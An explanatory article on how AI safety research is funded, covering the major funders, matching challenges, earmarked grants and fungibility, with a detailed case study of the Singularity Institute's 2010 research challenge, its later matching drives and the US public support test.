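# Matching challenges, earmarked grants and donor transparency in AI safety funding

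## Who pays for AI safety research, and on what terms

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals nobody intended. The companies that build these systems do a good deal of the research. Nonprofits, universities and government institutes do the rest, funded mostly by gifts, grants and public money because their work seldom produces anything to sell.

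AI safety nonprofits have long raised money by offering to match gifts, asking donors to pay for named projects, and publishing accounts that let donors judge the results. Matching goes back at least to 2009, when the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, began a matching drive. How much these methods benefit a donor depends on who else is giving, and how much.

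### The funders and their size

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety research. It researches and recommends grants, mostly for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Observer reported that their foundation held about $10 billion in November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025, and in September it expected to pass $1 billion for the year.

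Other funds collect money from donors and pass it on. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It uses a procedure called the S-Process to turn several evaluators' estimates into grant amounts. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), the fund allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and also runs its own funds. Manifund, which is much smaller, is a website where researchers post proposals and anyone can fund them.

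Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the fullest list of funders and gives each one's 2025 giving and expected 2026 giving. The last column of the table below shows the basis for each 2026 figure.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its own forecast; its public database showed $287m by mid-October |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate; no list of AI grants by 1 November |
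| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Plan for the year; over $60m mobilised by August |
| SFF | $35m | $64m | Recommendations of one finished round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected size of a first round without published results |
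| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11m | Ten months' grants, stretched to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | A €50m pledge, spread over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Ten months' grants, stretched to a year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Estimate |

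The columns add up to roughly $566 million and $1.85 billion. Funding has certainly grown, but these totals don't show that it has more than tripled, because the first consists mostly of past grants and the second mostly of plans. Some money is also counted twice. Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving and also supplied $29 million of SFF's 2026 round, and he and Tallinn both fund Lightcone Commons, a new fund that works much as SFF does. Manifund acknowledges the overlaps and thinks they do not change the picture much, which seems right for the order of magnitude. The smaller rows are less reliable. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund's grant database has $25 million in 2026 where the table has $40 million, and it itemises only 9% of Manifund's estimate of the fund's total giving to date. In the database's notes, Manifund calls such totals its "best guesses" for funders that do not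 report.

Commitments also differ from a year's spending. For example, Coefficient Giving's recent grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical research lab, covers two years. Read cautiously, the table shows that these funders gave somewhat over half a billion dollars in 2025, about 70% of it from Coefficient Giving.

Governments pay on a smaller scale, and much of their money stays in their own institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and does research in house, had a budget of £66 million for 2025/26. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned £60 million a year for the four years to 2029/30. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that the Budget of October 2026 added £120 million, equal to half the total planned for those four years. Only part of this money reaches outside researchers, and AISI puts its grant funding at more than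 £15 million. In the United States, the federal agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university teams awards of about $1.5 million each.

AI companies also fund outside work, often in kind. Nvidia has committed computing power that it values at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. On a smaller scale, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's own service, which, like Nvidia's computing power, do not cover salaries.

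Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this is a modelled projection that depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. The figure also covers giving to every cause, and AI safety's share is unknown. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that Anthropic, whose seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, has since gone public. Chen, Manifund's founder, also suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz hold much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash in AI valuations would reduce the wealth of established and new donors at the same time.

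The table leaves out small donors, and several of the big funds are closed to them in practice. Coefficient Giving is looking for partners who give more than $250,000 a year, Longview's private funds start at $100,000, and Lightcone Commons asks that donors have a real chance of distributing $50,000. Someone with $500 can give directly to a research organisation, to a project on Manifund, or to an open fund such as the Transformative AI Fund. They may well wonder what $500 adds when one funder is committing a billion dollars, which is why an offer to double the gift is attractive.

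### How a matching challenge works

In a matching challenge, a sponsor promises to add money in proportion to what others give before a deadline, up to a limit called the match cap. The match rate is the number of dollars the sponsor pays for each dollar from others, so 1x means one for one.

Suppose a sponsor offers a nonprofit a 1x match with a cap of $50,000, ending on 31 December. If other donors give $30,000 by that date, the sponsor pays $30,000 and the nonprofit has $60,000. If they give $70,000, the sponsor pays only $50,000 and the nonprofit has $120,000. A donor who gives $1,000 in the last week of December, after the others have passed $50,000, adds only $1,000, even if the nonprofit still advertises the match on its website.

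Match rates other than 1x are fairly common. In 2026 SFF announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which AI companies check one another's security under independent supervision. Tallinn promised at least $5 million outright and another $5 million "at a 1:2 matching rate", according to Manifund's summary. The $20 million maximum would make sense if he pays one dollar for every two from other funders, a match rate of 0.5x, so that he and they each contribute $10 million. He also offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that others gave $10 million too. Taken literally, that condition is a threshold, so the first $9 million from others would release none of his money.

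The rate matters less than what the sponsor does with leftover money. In the example where donors gave $30,000, the sponsor still holds $20,000 of the $50,000 on offer. If the sponsor keeps it or gives it to an unrelated charity, each donated dollar brought the nonprofit a second one. This is a counterfactual match, meaning that the recipient would not have received the matching money without the outside gift. But if the sponsor gives the nonprofit the remaining $20,000 in January, the nonprofit gets $50,000 from the sponsor however much donors give. Offers can also fall between these extremes. The marginal match, which is how many extra dollars the sponsor gives the nonprofit for each extra dollar donated, measures where an offer falls.

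### General support, earmarks and fungibility

General support is money the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. Coefficient Giving gave three years of general support, totaling $25.6 million, to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and now makes small grants itself. An earmarked grant, or restricted grant, is money for a named project or purpose. The Alignment Project, a pooled fund that the AI Security Institute set up, typically gives each project £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

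Recipients tend to prefer general support because it pays for rent and accounting and lets a research group drop a line of work that no longer looks promising. Donors may prefer an earmark because they like one project better than the rest of the organisation's work, or because a named project gives them something to check on later.

The problem with earmarks is that money is fungible, so a recipient can offset an earmarked gift by moving its other money elsewhere. For example, a charity might have $100,000 in unrestricted funds and already plan to spend $20,000 of it on a paper. If a donor then gives $20,000 earmarked for that paper, the charity can spend its own $20,000 on something else.

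| Spending on | Before the gift | After the gift |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Everything else | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $120,000 |

The charity spent the donor's $20,000 on the paper, as promised, and its accounts will show this. But the paper would have received the same amount without the gift. The gift freed $20,000 of unrestricted money, which the charity spent on its other work, so the donor has in effect given general support.

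An earmark increases spending on a project when it is larger than the sum the charity would have spent anyway. If the donor had given $35,000 for the paper and the charity had already planned to spend $20,000 on it, at least $15,000 would have been new money for the paper. If the charity had planned no paper, the whole gift would have been new money. A donor can therefore usefully ask what the charity would spend on the project without the gift. Audited accounts cannot show this, because they record only what the charity actually spent.

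Other funders can also offset an earmarked gift. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its principal supporters. When a group has several large funders, one of them may see that a project is already funded and reduce its own grant by the same amount. The small donor's gift has then saved the large funder money, which may still do good, though perhaps not where the small donor intended.

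### What a donor would want to know

A donor who has answered one of these appeals might naturally ask whether the gift brought in other money, whether it paid for what the donor chose, and whether the donor can find out what resulted from it.

Donors can't directly observe what a matching sponsor would have done without their gift, or what a charity would have done without their earmark. This makes it hard to tell whether a gift brought in other money or paid for the chosen project. A sponsor can help by saying beforehand what will happen to unmatched funds, and a charity can help by publishing its budget before it asks for earmarked gifts. It is harder to find out what the money achieved, because research has no unit that can be counted the way a charity counts the mosquito nets it hands out. In AI safety, the harm that the work is meant to prevent may also be years away, or may never happen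 for unrelated reasons.

Donors find it hard to judge funders partly because funders are willing to back long shots. *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), compares the fund's managers to a hedge fund or a venture capital firm that bets on many start-ups and hopes to profit from a few. This is a reasonable way to fund uncertain work, but it means a donor can learn very little from a failed project, since a good portfolio would contain many of them.

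Research results are slow to arrive as well, so people judge grants by other measures in the meantime. In August 2023, four grantmakers with budgets from Manifund gave $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus. Three years later, *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Manifund's review of the programme, put the notional value of that stake at $7.6 million, 53 times the original sum. The increase came from Timaeus's merger with Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. This is decent evidence that the early donors spotted a group that a well-staffed funder later thought highly of. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of the research, because the multiple measures money raised and would be the same if the results turned out to be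 wrong.

Researchers may also have good reasons to keep findings private. In December 2025 a Manifund grantmaker gave $24,000 to a project on isolating knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in language models. Someone could misuse a full account of work like that. But if researchers withhold it, even a donor who agrees with the secrecy can't check the work.

Relying on experts has limits. Zvi Mowshowitz has served three times as a recommender, evaluating applications to SFF. Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, writes that he worked well over the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every application that looked exciting, so he relied on rules of thumb. Automated help has a different limit. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ran an AI forecaster on a set of AI safety proposals, averaging 78 searches for each. *Using forecasts to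 inform donation decisions* explains that the resulting probabilities concern one stated outcome per proposal and don't measure the value of the work. For example, a project can deliver a promised paper on time even if the paper is of no use to anyone.

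## The 2010 Singularity Research Challenge: matched gifts for named papers

On 23 December 2009 the Singularity Institute opened a matching challenge in which donors could also choose which research paper to fund. The institute, then almost ten years old, had as one of its core aims the study of what it called Friendly AI, meaning AI that acts benevolently because its goals agree with human values. MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* lists five sponsors: Edwin Evans, Rolf Nelson, Henrik Jonsson, Jason Joachim and Robert Lecnik. Together they offered to match up to $100,000 in gifts, dollar for dollar, until 28 February 2010, so the challenge could bring in $200,000 for the institute's work that year.

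The institute also promised to be more open. Khan's short blog post, *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, quoted the announcement as it stood during the drive, when the institute wrote that it had put "more details of our ongoing and potential work online than ever before", so that readers could see its projects and fund the ones they liked best. The copy now on the institute's website lacks this sentence and uses the name MIRI throughout.

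Two days before the deadline, donors had given $88,160, leaving the drive $11,840 short. On the last day, Khan (2010) shared the institute's appeal in a second post, *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*. He estimated that about a third of his readers were sympathetic to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Many of the late gifts were small. One running count showed 45 new donors giving a total of $4,500, an average of $100 each. The drive reached its goal on the last day, and MIRI's *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010) thanked the donors and sponsors the day after.

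The sponsors therefore owed the whole $100,000. The institute did not explain in its announcement whether they would have kept the remaining $11,840 if the drive had stopped at $88,160. The total also does not show how much the drive added. One donor gave the institute 22.5% of a year's income, mostly during the drive, and might well have given the money at another time of year without a match.

### How a donor paid for a paper

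The institute published a list of grant proposals, many of them for academic papers. A donor could direct a gift to a specific proposal or leave it in the general fund. Once the combined gifts to a proposal covered its budget, the institute moved it to its file of "active projects", which meant that the institute had enough money for the work and had publicly committed to funding it.

This gave donors somewhat more than an ordinary earmark, because anyone could later ask what had happened to a project on the active list. But a donor who gave $500 towards a $6,000 paper depended on other people choosing the same paper, and the institute did not say in the announcement what it would do with gifts to a proposal that never reached its budget.

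Donors who gave at least $1,000 could also contact Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, to discuss a new research topic, according to *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), a post on a blog about reducing suffering. (SIAI was the institute's usual abbreviation at the time.) The blogger encouraged utilitarians, who judge actions by how much happiness and suffering they cause, to take up the offer. One suggested topic was which kinds of computation should count as suffering.

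In an undated comment under the post, the blogger mentioned a donation to the institute that was already funding a series of papers on what advanced AI would mean for animal suffering. The institute would probably not have chosen this subject on its own, so the earmark may well have paid for something new. Even so, the topic had shifted somewhat from what the donor cared about most, to interest people who cared less about wild animals in particular.

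### The budget for the anthropics paper

The blogger also copied the budget for one proposal, a paper on anthropics. Anthropics is the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist to make observations. For example, the fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth may not show that it evolves easily, since nobody would be around to notice on a planet where it had failed to evolve.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
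|---|---|---|
| Usual time for a conference paper | The institute's standard estimate | 1.25 person-months |
| Time for this paper | 1.25 × 1.5, because it drew on many topics | 1.9 person-months |
| Researcher time | 1.9 × $2,400 a month | $4,560 |
| Conference fees, flights and motel | | $1,400 |
| Total | | $5,960 |

The multiplication in the second row gives 1.875, and rounding it up to 1.9 added $60 to the cost.

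This is a good budget in some respects, and few charities give small donors this much detail. A donor could see that about three quarters of the money would pay for a researcher's time, and could question each assumption separately. Someone who thought the paper would take four months instead of two could work out that it would cost $11,000.

However, $2,400 a month, or $28,800 a year, looks low for a skilled full-time researcher. A commenter on *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a 2011 article on the community website LessWrong, put the cost of employing a researcher for two years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $200,000, including travel, administration and a share of overheads. That is roughly $8,300 a month. At that rate, 1.9 months would cost about $15,800, more than two and a half times the Singularity Institute's budget for the whole paper.

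The difference probably reflects how the institute found its researchers. Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* offered fellows room, board and airfare if they needed it, but no other stipend. The low monthly cost may therefore have been accurate, if capable people were willing to work on those terms and could finish a paper without much supervision.

The budget had no line for supervision or for work after a rejection. It also listed no author, delivery date or estimate of the chance that the paper would fail. These omissions matter more than the exact monthly rate, because a donor comparing two proposals would want to know which was more likely to produce a paper. A donor also couldn't tell from the budget whether the institute planned to write the paper anyway.

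### Most donors left the choice to the institute

When the drive reached $100,000, the running tally showed $78,455 in the general fund. That leaves $21,545 for particular proposals, about a fifth of the total.

Two donors who gave $500 each explained their choices at the time. One funded a paper on "hard takeoff", the idea that an AI system might go from roughly human ability to far greater ability very quickly, and hoped it would make more AI researchers take the possibility seriously. The other considered funding a paper on how many lives a dollar could save through AI safety work, but gave to the general fund instead, saying the institute was a better judge of where the money should go.

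The second donor's reasoning is hard to fault. Someone who trusts an organisation enough to give it $500 will often trust it to choose between two papers, and the budgets did not help much with that choice because they gave each paper's cost but not its value. By the summer of 2011 the institute was running another match, announced in *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), to raise money for its research programme and annual conference.

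### What became of the papers

The fullest public account of the results is in the comments under *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, an article that proposed paying for a hundred good papers to persuade AI researchers to take safety seriously. A reader asked what had happened to the papers from the 2010 challenge, and a reply from around June 2011, about fifteen months after the drive closed, went through the proposals one by one.

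Carl Shulman almost certainly wrote the account. The writer mentioned a paper "by myself and Anders Sandberg" and another he had written with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and other people in the discussion referred to a participant as Carl. *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* dates his writing on LessWrong from March 2009 to June 2013. Notes from February 2011, which Open Philanthropy (2011) later kept on its website, describe Shulman and Salamon as working to get the group's ideas published in academia. He was therefore reporting partly on his own work, which makes the account's frankness more credible.

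| Proposal | Progress by about June 2011 |
|---|---|
| The Coherence of Human Goals | Paper at AGI-10, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| Software Minds and Endogenous Growth | Paper at a 2010 conference; not yet a journal article |
| Containing superintelligence | Paper accepted by a conference that was then cancelled, and seeking another venue; Shulman believed a book had also accepted a chapter by Daniel Dewey |
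| Whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer) and AGI | Late; submitted to a journal after several talks |
| Collective action problems and AI risk | Submitted to the same book |
| AI risk philanthropy | An outside author never delivered; a replacement had not finished |
| Singularity FAQ | A version existed |
| Landing pages (introductory web pages) | One for academics was in place |
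| Visitors grants | Used |

Of the six papers in the table, two had reached a conference, three were still on their way to publication and one was unfinished. None had yet appeared in a journal. Shulman also mentioned two papers that donors had funded before the challenge, for a special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines*. Their publication became uncertain after the issue was cancelled.

He attributed most of the delay to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. In particular, the institute had overestimated how easily it could get skilled people to make progress through the Visiting Fellows programme and other means. This is plausible, but the table does not show how wrong the budgets were. An estimate of 1.9 person-months covers only hours of work, and a paper that takes two months to write can easily spend a year waiting for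 reviewers. The institute could hardly have budgeted for two cancellations either.

Neither the anthropics paper nor the hard-takeoff paper appears under a recognisable name in Shulman's list. The donor who gave $500 for the hard-takeoff paper could not have learned from the list whether the institute had written it, dropped it or merged it with something else. The paper on lives saved per dollar, which the other donor had considered, was probably the one on AI risk philanthropy. If so, that donor was lucky to have left the money in the general fund.

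Shulman was blunt about the promise of openness, writing that "delivery of the planned reporting infrastructure failed badly", but he did not describe what the institute had planned. A donor learned about the papers only because somebody asked under an unrelated article and a well-informed person answered. Another participant in the discussion complained that the technical papers promised in the drive had not appeared. The complaint was a little unfair, since two papers had reached conferences, but a critic without inside knowledge had no easy way to find them.

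The failure weakens an argument that another comment in the same discussion made in the institute's favour. Someone had asked whether the institute could move money to outside researchers if they proved more promising. The reply was that the institute held no large reserves and most potential funding remained with donors, who could easily give it to someone else. Donors' freedom to give elsewhere does discipline the institute, but only if they can tell how the work is going. The comment itself described informed donors as part of what made the arrangement flexible.

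### Whether an earmark changed what the institute did

MIRI was fairly open about fungibility. In the original announcement, it explained that some projects would go ahead without earmarked donations, using money from the general fund, but that many would not.

The announcement did not identify those projects, so donors who covered the $5,960 for the anthropics paper could not tell whether they were funding additional research or, in effect, giving general support. A one-word label beside each proposal would have made this clear.

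Later events suggest that the institute would have pursued quite a few of the proposals anyway. Shulman wrote that only two papers drew specific funding and that people mostly weren't interested in paying for particular projects, but he reported some progress on almost everything in his list. The Software Minds paper received no earmarked donations and still reached a conference. On 25 March 2010, less than four weeks after the drive ended, Salamon directed fellowship applicants to the proposals page for a list of "some current projects", without distinguishing the funded ones from the rest.

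This evidence isn't conclusive. The drive raised $78,455 in general donations, not counting the match, and the institute might have dropped several projects without it. An earmark could also have led the institute to work on a paper sooner. Comparing the progress of the two funded papers with that of the others would help check this, but Shulman did not identify the two.

It is also doubtful that a lack of money held the papers back. In December 2009 the institute wrote that its work was limited by how much it could spend on skilled staff and Visiting Fellows. By 2011 Shulman was blaming the difficulty of getting skilled people to make progress. More money can help, for instance by funding salaries that attract better candidates, but a budget of $2,400 a month did not allow for such salaries. If nobody suitable was free to write the paper, a donor's $5,960 could not produce it, even if the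 institute set the money aside for it.

A larger earmark is more likely to change what an organisation does. Participants in the 2011 discussion considered this for the Future of Humanity Institute, which worked on many subjects besides AI. One suggested that earmarked money could create a post specifically for work on machine intelligence, whose results would be easier to follow. Another objected that this would take a very large sum, and was told it would take $200,000 for one researcher. That amount would have led to a new hire. It was more than thirty times the $5,960 anthropics budget, which could at most change how existing staff spent their time.

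Earmarks that do change an organisation's work have a drawback. Someone from the Future of Humanity Institute replied that a shortage of unrestricted money had forced it to pursue academic grants, and so to do some research it considered less relevant. An earmark has the most effect when the recipient would have preferred to do something else, and the recipient may be right. A donor who knows the field well can reasonably overrule an organisation, but most of the Singularity Institute's donors evidently did not want to.

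### Where the matching money went

The match made the value of an earmark harder to work out. When a donor gave $500 to the hard-takeoff paper, the sponsors owed another $500. If that money also went to the paper, the paper gained $1,000, and donors needed to give only $2,980 of its $5,960 budget. If it went to the general fund, the paper gained $500 and donors had to give the full $5,960. The donor who chose that paper seems to have expected the matching money to support it too. When MIRI announced the result, it did not say where the matching money went and gave no breakdown by project.

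There is slight evidence that the matching money went to the general fund. Late in the drive, the institute wrote that the proceeds would support all its activities, including its core staff, its conference and the Visiting Fellows. The amounts also suggest this, but not conclusively. If the sponsors' money had gone to the same projects as the earmarked gifts, the $21,545 would have become $43,090, enough for seven papers at the price of the anthropics paper, but only two papers drew specific funding. However, donors may have spread their gifts over many proposals without fully funding them, or paid for the visitors grants and the web pages.

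A donor who cared mainly about the hard-takeoff paper would have wanted to know whether the matching money also went to that paper. If it went to the general fund, a $500 gift still brought the institute $1,000, but the match did not double the donor's contribution to the paper.

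## The Singularity Institute's later matching challenges, 2010 to 2015

By its second matching challenge, in the winter of 2010–2011, the Singularity Institute had apparently taken down the page of grant proposals that let donors choose a paper to fund. A donor on LessWrong asked why. From then on the institute asked mainly for general support, usually in two drives a year, one in summer and one in winter. The table covers seven of these drives and leaves out the summers of 2012 and 2014.

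| Drive | Deadline | Offer | Raised, including any match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn–Evans, winter 2010–11 | 20 January 2011 | 1x, cap $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Summer 2011 | 31 August 2011 | 1x, cap $125,000 | $250,000 sought |
| End of 2011 | 20 January 2012, later 20 February | No match mentioned; goal $100,000 | $143,049 |
| Winter 2012–13 | 5 January 2013, later 20 January | 1x, cap $115,000 | $230,000 |
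| Summer 2013 | 15 August 2013 | Match; cap $200,000 if the rate was 1x | $400,000 |
| Winter 2013–14 | 15 January 2014 | 1x, or 3x for new large donors; cap probably $250,000 | Roughly $330,000 to $400,000 (estimate) |
| Summer 2015 | Six weeks from mid-July | No match; five spending targets | $631,957 |

MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* named two sponsors, Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who had also backed the first challenge. Once other donors had given $125,000, MIRI declared the challenge met and reported a total of $250,000. The winter drive of 2012–13 ended the same way, with MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) reporting a total of exactly twice the cap. These totals show little about how much donors were willing to give, because the institute stopped counting when the sponsors' money ran out.

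The summer 2011 drive had about twenty sponsors. One reader doubted that they would keep their money if the drive fell short. An apparent sponsor with $1,100 set aside replied with what he called a non-binding plan. If the drive reached only 80% of its goal, he would give 80% of his money and spend the rest on a party. Microsoft would match whatever he gave, so each outside dollar matched from his share would bring in two more. His plan answers the doubt well, but his share was less than 1% of the cap.

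The next drive had no match, as far as its announcement shows. MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) asked for $100,000 towards a new website, research papers and a bigger Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Donations came in slowly at first, and Louie appealed to LessWrong readers in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. A fairly regular donor replied that he had not heard of the drive until then. Another reader pointed out that the Summit usually broke even or made a little money, so his gift would not decide whether it went ahead.

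The institute extended the drive by a month. On 5 February 2012, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012) reported that the drive was about $30,000 short of its goal. It closed on 20 February with $143,048.84 from 101 donors, according to MIRI's *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012), so about half the money came in the last two weeks.

Those 101 donors gave more than outside donors had given in the Tallinn–Evans challenge, where the institute promised to double their donations. This is only weak evidence against matching, because people who might otherwise have sponsored a match could have donated directly, and one or two of them could account for the late surge.

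### Peter Thiel's triple match

In the winter of 2013–14 the institute, by then called MIRI, had a single sponsor for its matching challenge, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. According to *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* (2013), he would pay $1 for every dollar donated, but $3 for every dollar from a "new large donor", defined as someone who had previously given the organisation less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged $5,000 or more.

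| Earlier gifts, in total | New gift | Match rate | Thiel pays | MIRI receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4,999 | 1x | $4,999 | $9,998 |
| $0 | $5,000 | 3x | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| $4,999 | $5,000 | 3x | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | 1x | $5,000 | $10,000 |

The first two donors in the table differ by one dollar, but the one who reaches $5,000 brings in $10,001 more from Thiel. More realistically, a newcomer who planned to give $3,000 could give $2,000 more and raise Thiel's payment from $3,000 to $15,000. A donor who had already given $5,000 over the years had no such incentive, since Thiel matched a $5,000 gift from them at a third of the newcomer's rate.

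MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) described how hard it was to win over people who had not already spent time around its ideas. Thiel's rule suited this situation because "new" donors could include people who had read about MIRI for years and given it small sums. The triple match rewarded them for making a first large gift.

MIRI finished the drive three weeks early. Its *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013) credited the 3x matching rate, which had worked better than MIRI hoped and attracted ten new large donors. However, the drive was fast partly because a dollar matched at 3x uses up the sponsor's money three times as fast as one matched at 1x.

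MIRI's accounts list $250,000 from Thiel for the year to February 2014. If all of it was matching money, the ten new large donors gave or pledged a total of at least $50,000, which used up at least $150,000 of the match. At most $100,000 would have been left to match other gifts at 1x. Outside donors would therefore have supplied no more than $150,000, and perhaps as little as $83,000 if nearly everything came from new large donors. With a 1x match for all gifts, they would have had to supply $250,000 to release the same sum.

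When a match is certain to reach its cap, an individual gift doesn't increase the total the matching donor pays. Someone who gave $1,000 early in the drive released $1,000 of Thiel's money that a later donor's gift would soon have released anyway. When the drive ended, MIRI told undecided donors to give to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate organisation that had grown out of MIRI. An early gift to MIRI may therefore have led a later donor to give to CFAR instead.

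### Deadlines, progress bars and votes

A deadline can persuade people to give who would otherwise keep putting it off, but it can also just change the date of a gift. During the Tallinn–Evans challenge, one donor was annoyed that he had made his annual gift a few days too early, and promised to make his 2011 gift before the match closed. Another resolved to check for upcoming matches before giving to anything.

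The institute's deadlines were also less firm than they looked. It moved the end of that winter's match from 5 to 20 January (*2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute*, 2012), so donors who had rushed to give by the 5th gained nothing by it. Agreeing to an extension suggests that a sponsor wants to pay.

Progress bars showed donors how much remained to be raised, and a small gap near the end of a drive can be hard to resist. At 8:45 on the last evening of the summer 2013 drive, the organisation announced on Facebook that it needed only $555 more. Eight minutes later Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly that amount, according to MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013). His gift had the same financial effect as any other $555 in the drive, but it was presumably more satisfying to give.

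Donors could also expect some recognition. After the Tallinn–Evans challenge, the institute planned a public page where donors could give their name, location and reasons for donating. Donors were already announcing their gifts in discussion on LessWrong. Early in the challenge, one reader added up the announced gifts and got about $6,700, when the progress bar stood at about $8,500.

Readers of the site vote comments up or down, and the votes add to a user's score, called karma. They readily upvoted donors. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced the 2015 drive there under the username So8res in *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* (So8res, 2015), and the comments below the post show that the size of a gift had little effect on the votes.

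| Announced gift | Votes |
|---|---|
| $25,000, plus $6,000 from an employer | 77 |
| $5,000, on top of $1,000 a month | 74 |
| $300 | 60 |
| $200 | 50 |
| $100 | 49 |

The largest donor gave 250 times as much as the smallest and received about one and a half times as many votes. Votes also depend on other things, such as who is commenting and how early. Still, a reader who announced a $100 donation could expect a warm reception, and announcing $200 instead would not have made it much warmer.

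Some of this clearly affected behaviour. In the winter of 2010–2011 one donor gave "a little extra" because of social pressure from other people's gifts, and another reader joked that the institute had found a way to sell karma. The institute maintained LessWrong and its salaried staff wrote much of the core content, so people were earning this approval on the recipient's own site. The audience included major donors. When MIRI surveyed people who had given more than $3,000 in 2013, 21 of about 35 had first come across it through posts by its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, on LessWrong or an earlier blog.

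Public praise can encourage people to give more than they should. One user announced a gift of $2,700, the whole balance of his bank account, and promised to find more before the challenge ended. When other readers asked whether this was wise, he explained that he had a secure job and substantial savings in stocks and bonds. That is reassuring in his case, but the same thread could have encouraged someone without savings to give too much. Another user was downvoted after arguing that the institute was unlikely to be the best use of a donation. Readers who downvoted him cited his tone and reasoning, but he attributed the votes to a dislike of disagreement on the site.

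### Why a charity with rich donors needs small gifts

During the summer drive of 2011, a reader cited a warning on the institute's website as a reason to make small gifts. The institute had said it was running short of "public support", a legal measure of how widely a charity draws its money. American tax law uses this measure to separate public charities from private foundations, which depend mainly on one or a few sources. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test* explains that the two kinds of organisation face different rules.

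*Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), describes two versions of the public support test, both covering five years. Under the version suited to a charity that relies on donations, at least one third of its support must come from the general public. A charity with a share between 10% and one third can still qualify, but it must describe the facts and circumstances that make it a publicly supported organisation.

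Charities with rich donors face a difficulty because only a limited amount of each donor's money counts as public support. According to Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025), gifts from any one individual, company or private foundation count only up to 2% of the charity's total support. If the total is $100,000, only the first $2,000 from each donor counts. The limit generally doesn't apply to grants from governments or publicly supported charities.

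Suppose three rich donors give a charity $600,000 each over five years, and everyone else's gifts are well below the 2% limit.

| | No small gifts | $200,000 in small gifts | $700,000 in small gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total support | $1,800,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Limit per donor (2%) | $36,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Counted from the three rich donors | $108,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
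| Counted from small donors | $0 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Public support | $108,000 | $320,000 | $850,000 |
| Share of total | 6% | 16% | 34% |
| Result | Fails | Must make its case to the IRS | Passes |

Three rich donors can never supply more than 6% by themselves, however much they give, and larger gifts from them lower the charity's share. If the charity in the middle column received another $500,000 from one of the three, its share would fall from 16% to 14%. The same amount in small gifts would instead raise it to 34%.

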